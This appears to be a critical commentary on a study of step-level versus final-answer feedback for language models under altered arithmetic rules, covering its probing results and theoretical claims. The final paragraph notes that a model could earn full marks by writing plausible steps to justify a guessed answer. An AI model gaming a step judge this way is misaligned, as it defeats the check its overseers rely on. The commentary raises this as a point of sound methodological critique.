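Feedback on each step made little difference under the standard rules but a large difference under the changed rules. Models trained on final answers often restated the new rule correctly, then calculated in the usual order. But the experiment varied the feedback, not the amount of compression, so it can't show that compression caused the failures. The models also knew the usual order of operations before this training, so without scores for the original models, we can't tell from the table whether training on final answers created the problem or left it in place.

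The researchers then looked for the new rule inside the models. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states to detect which operation a symbol stood for when, say, a plus sign meant multiplication. The classifiers did little better than chance at every layer of the models trained on final answers, but their accuracy rose in the later layers of the models trained on each step. These results come from a single run per model.

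Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the internal state had almost no information about the new rule beyond the shortcut. But the rule was in the prompt, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost always leave a language model in different states, so the information can't have been missing. It was probably present in a form that a simple classifier couldn't read and the model didn't use. Measuring mutual information would not have revealed the problem.

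Feedback on each step changes the reward, not the amount of information. Chen and colleagues' third theorem explains the advantage of this feedback by assuming that a shortcut can't produce steps that pass inspection, so a model that earns full marks can't be relying on a shortcut. They acknowledge that a reliable judge of every step is expensive, and hard to build where the correct steps are unclear. If the judge accepts plausible steps written to justify a guessed answer, the model can still earn full marks with the shortcut.
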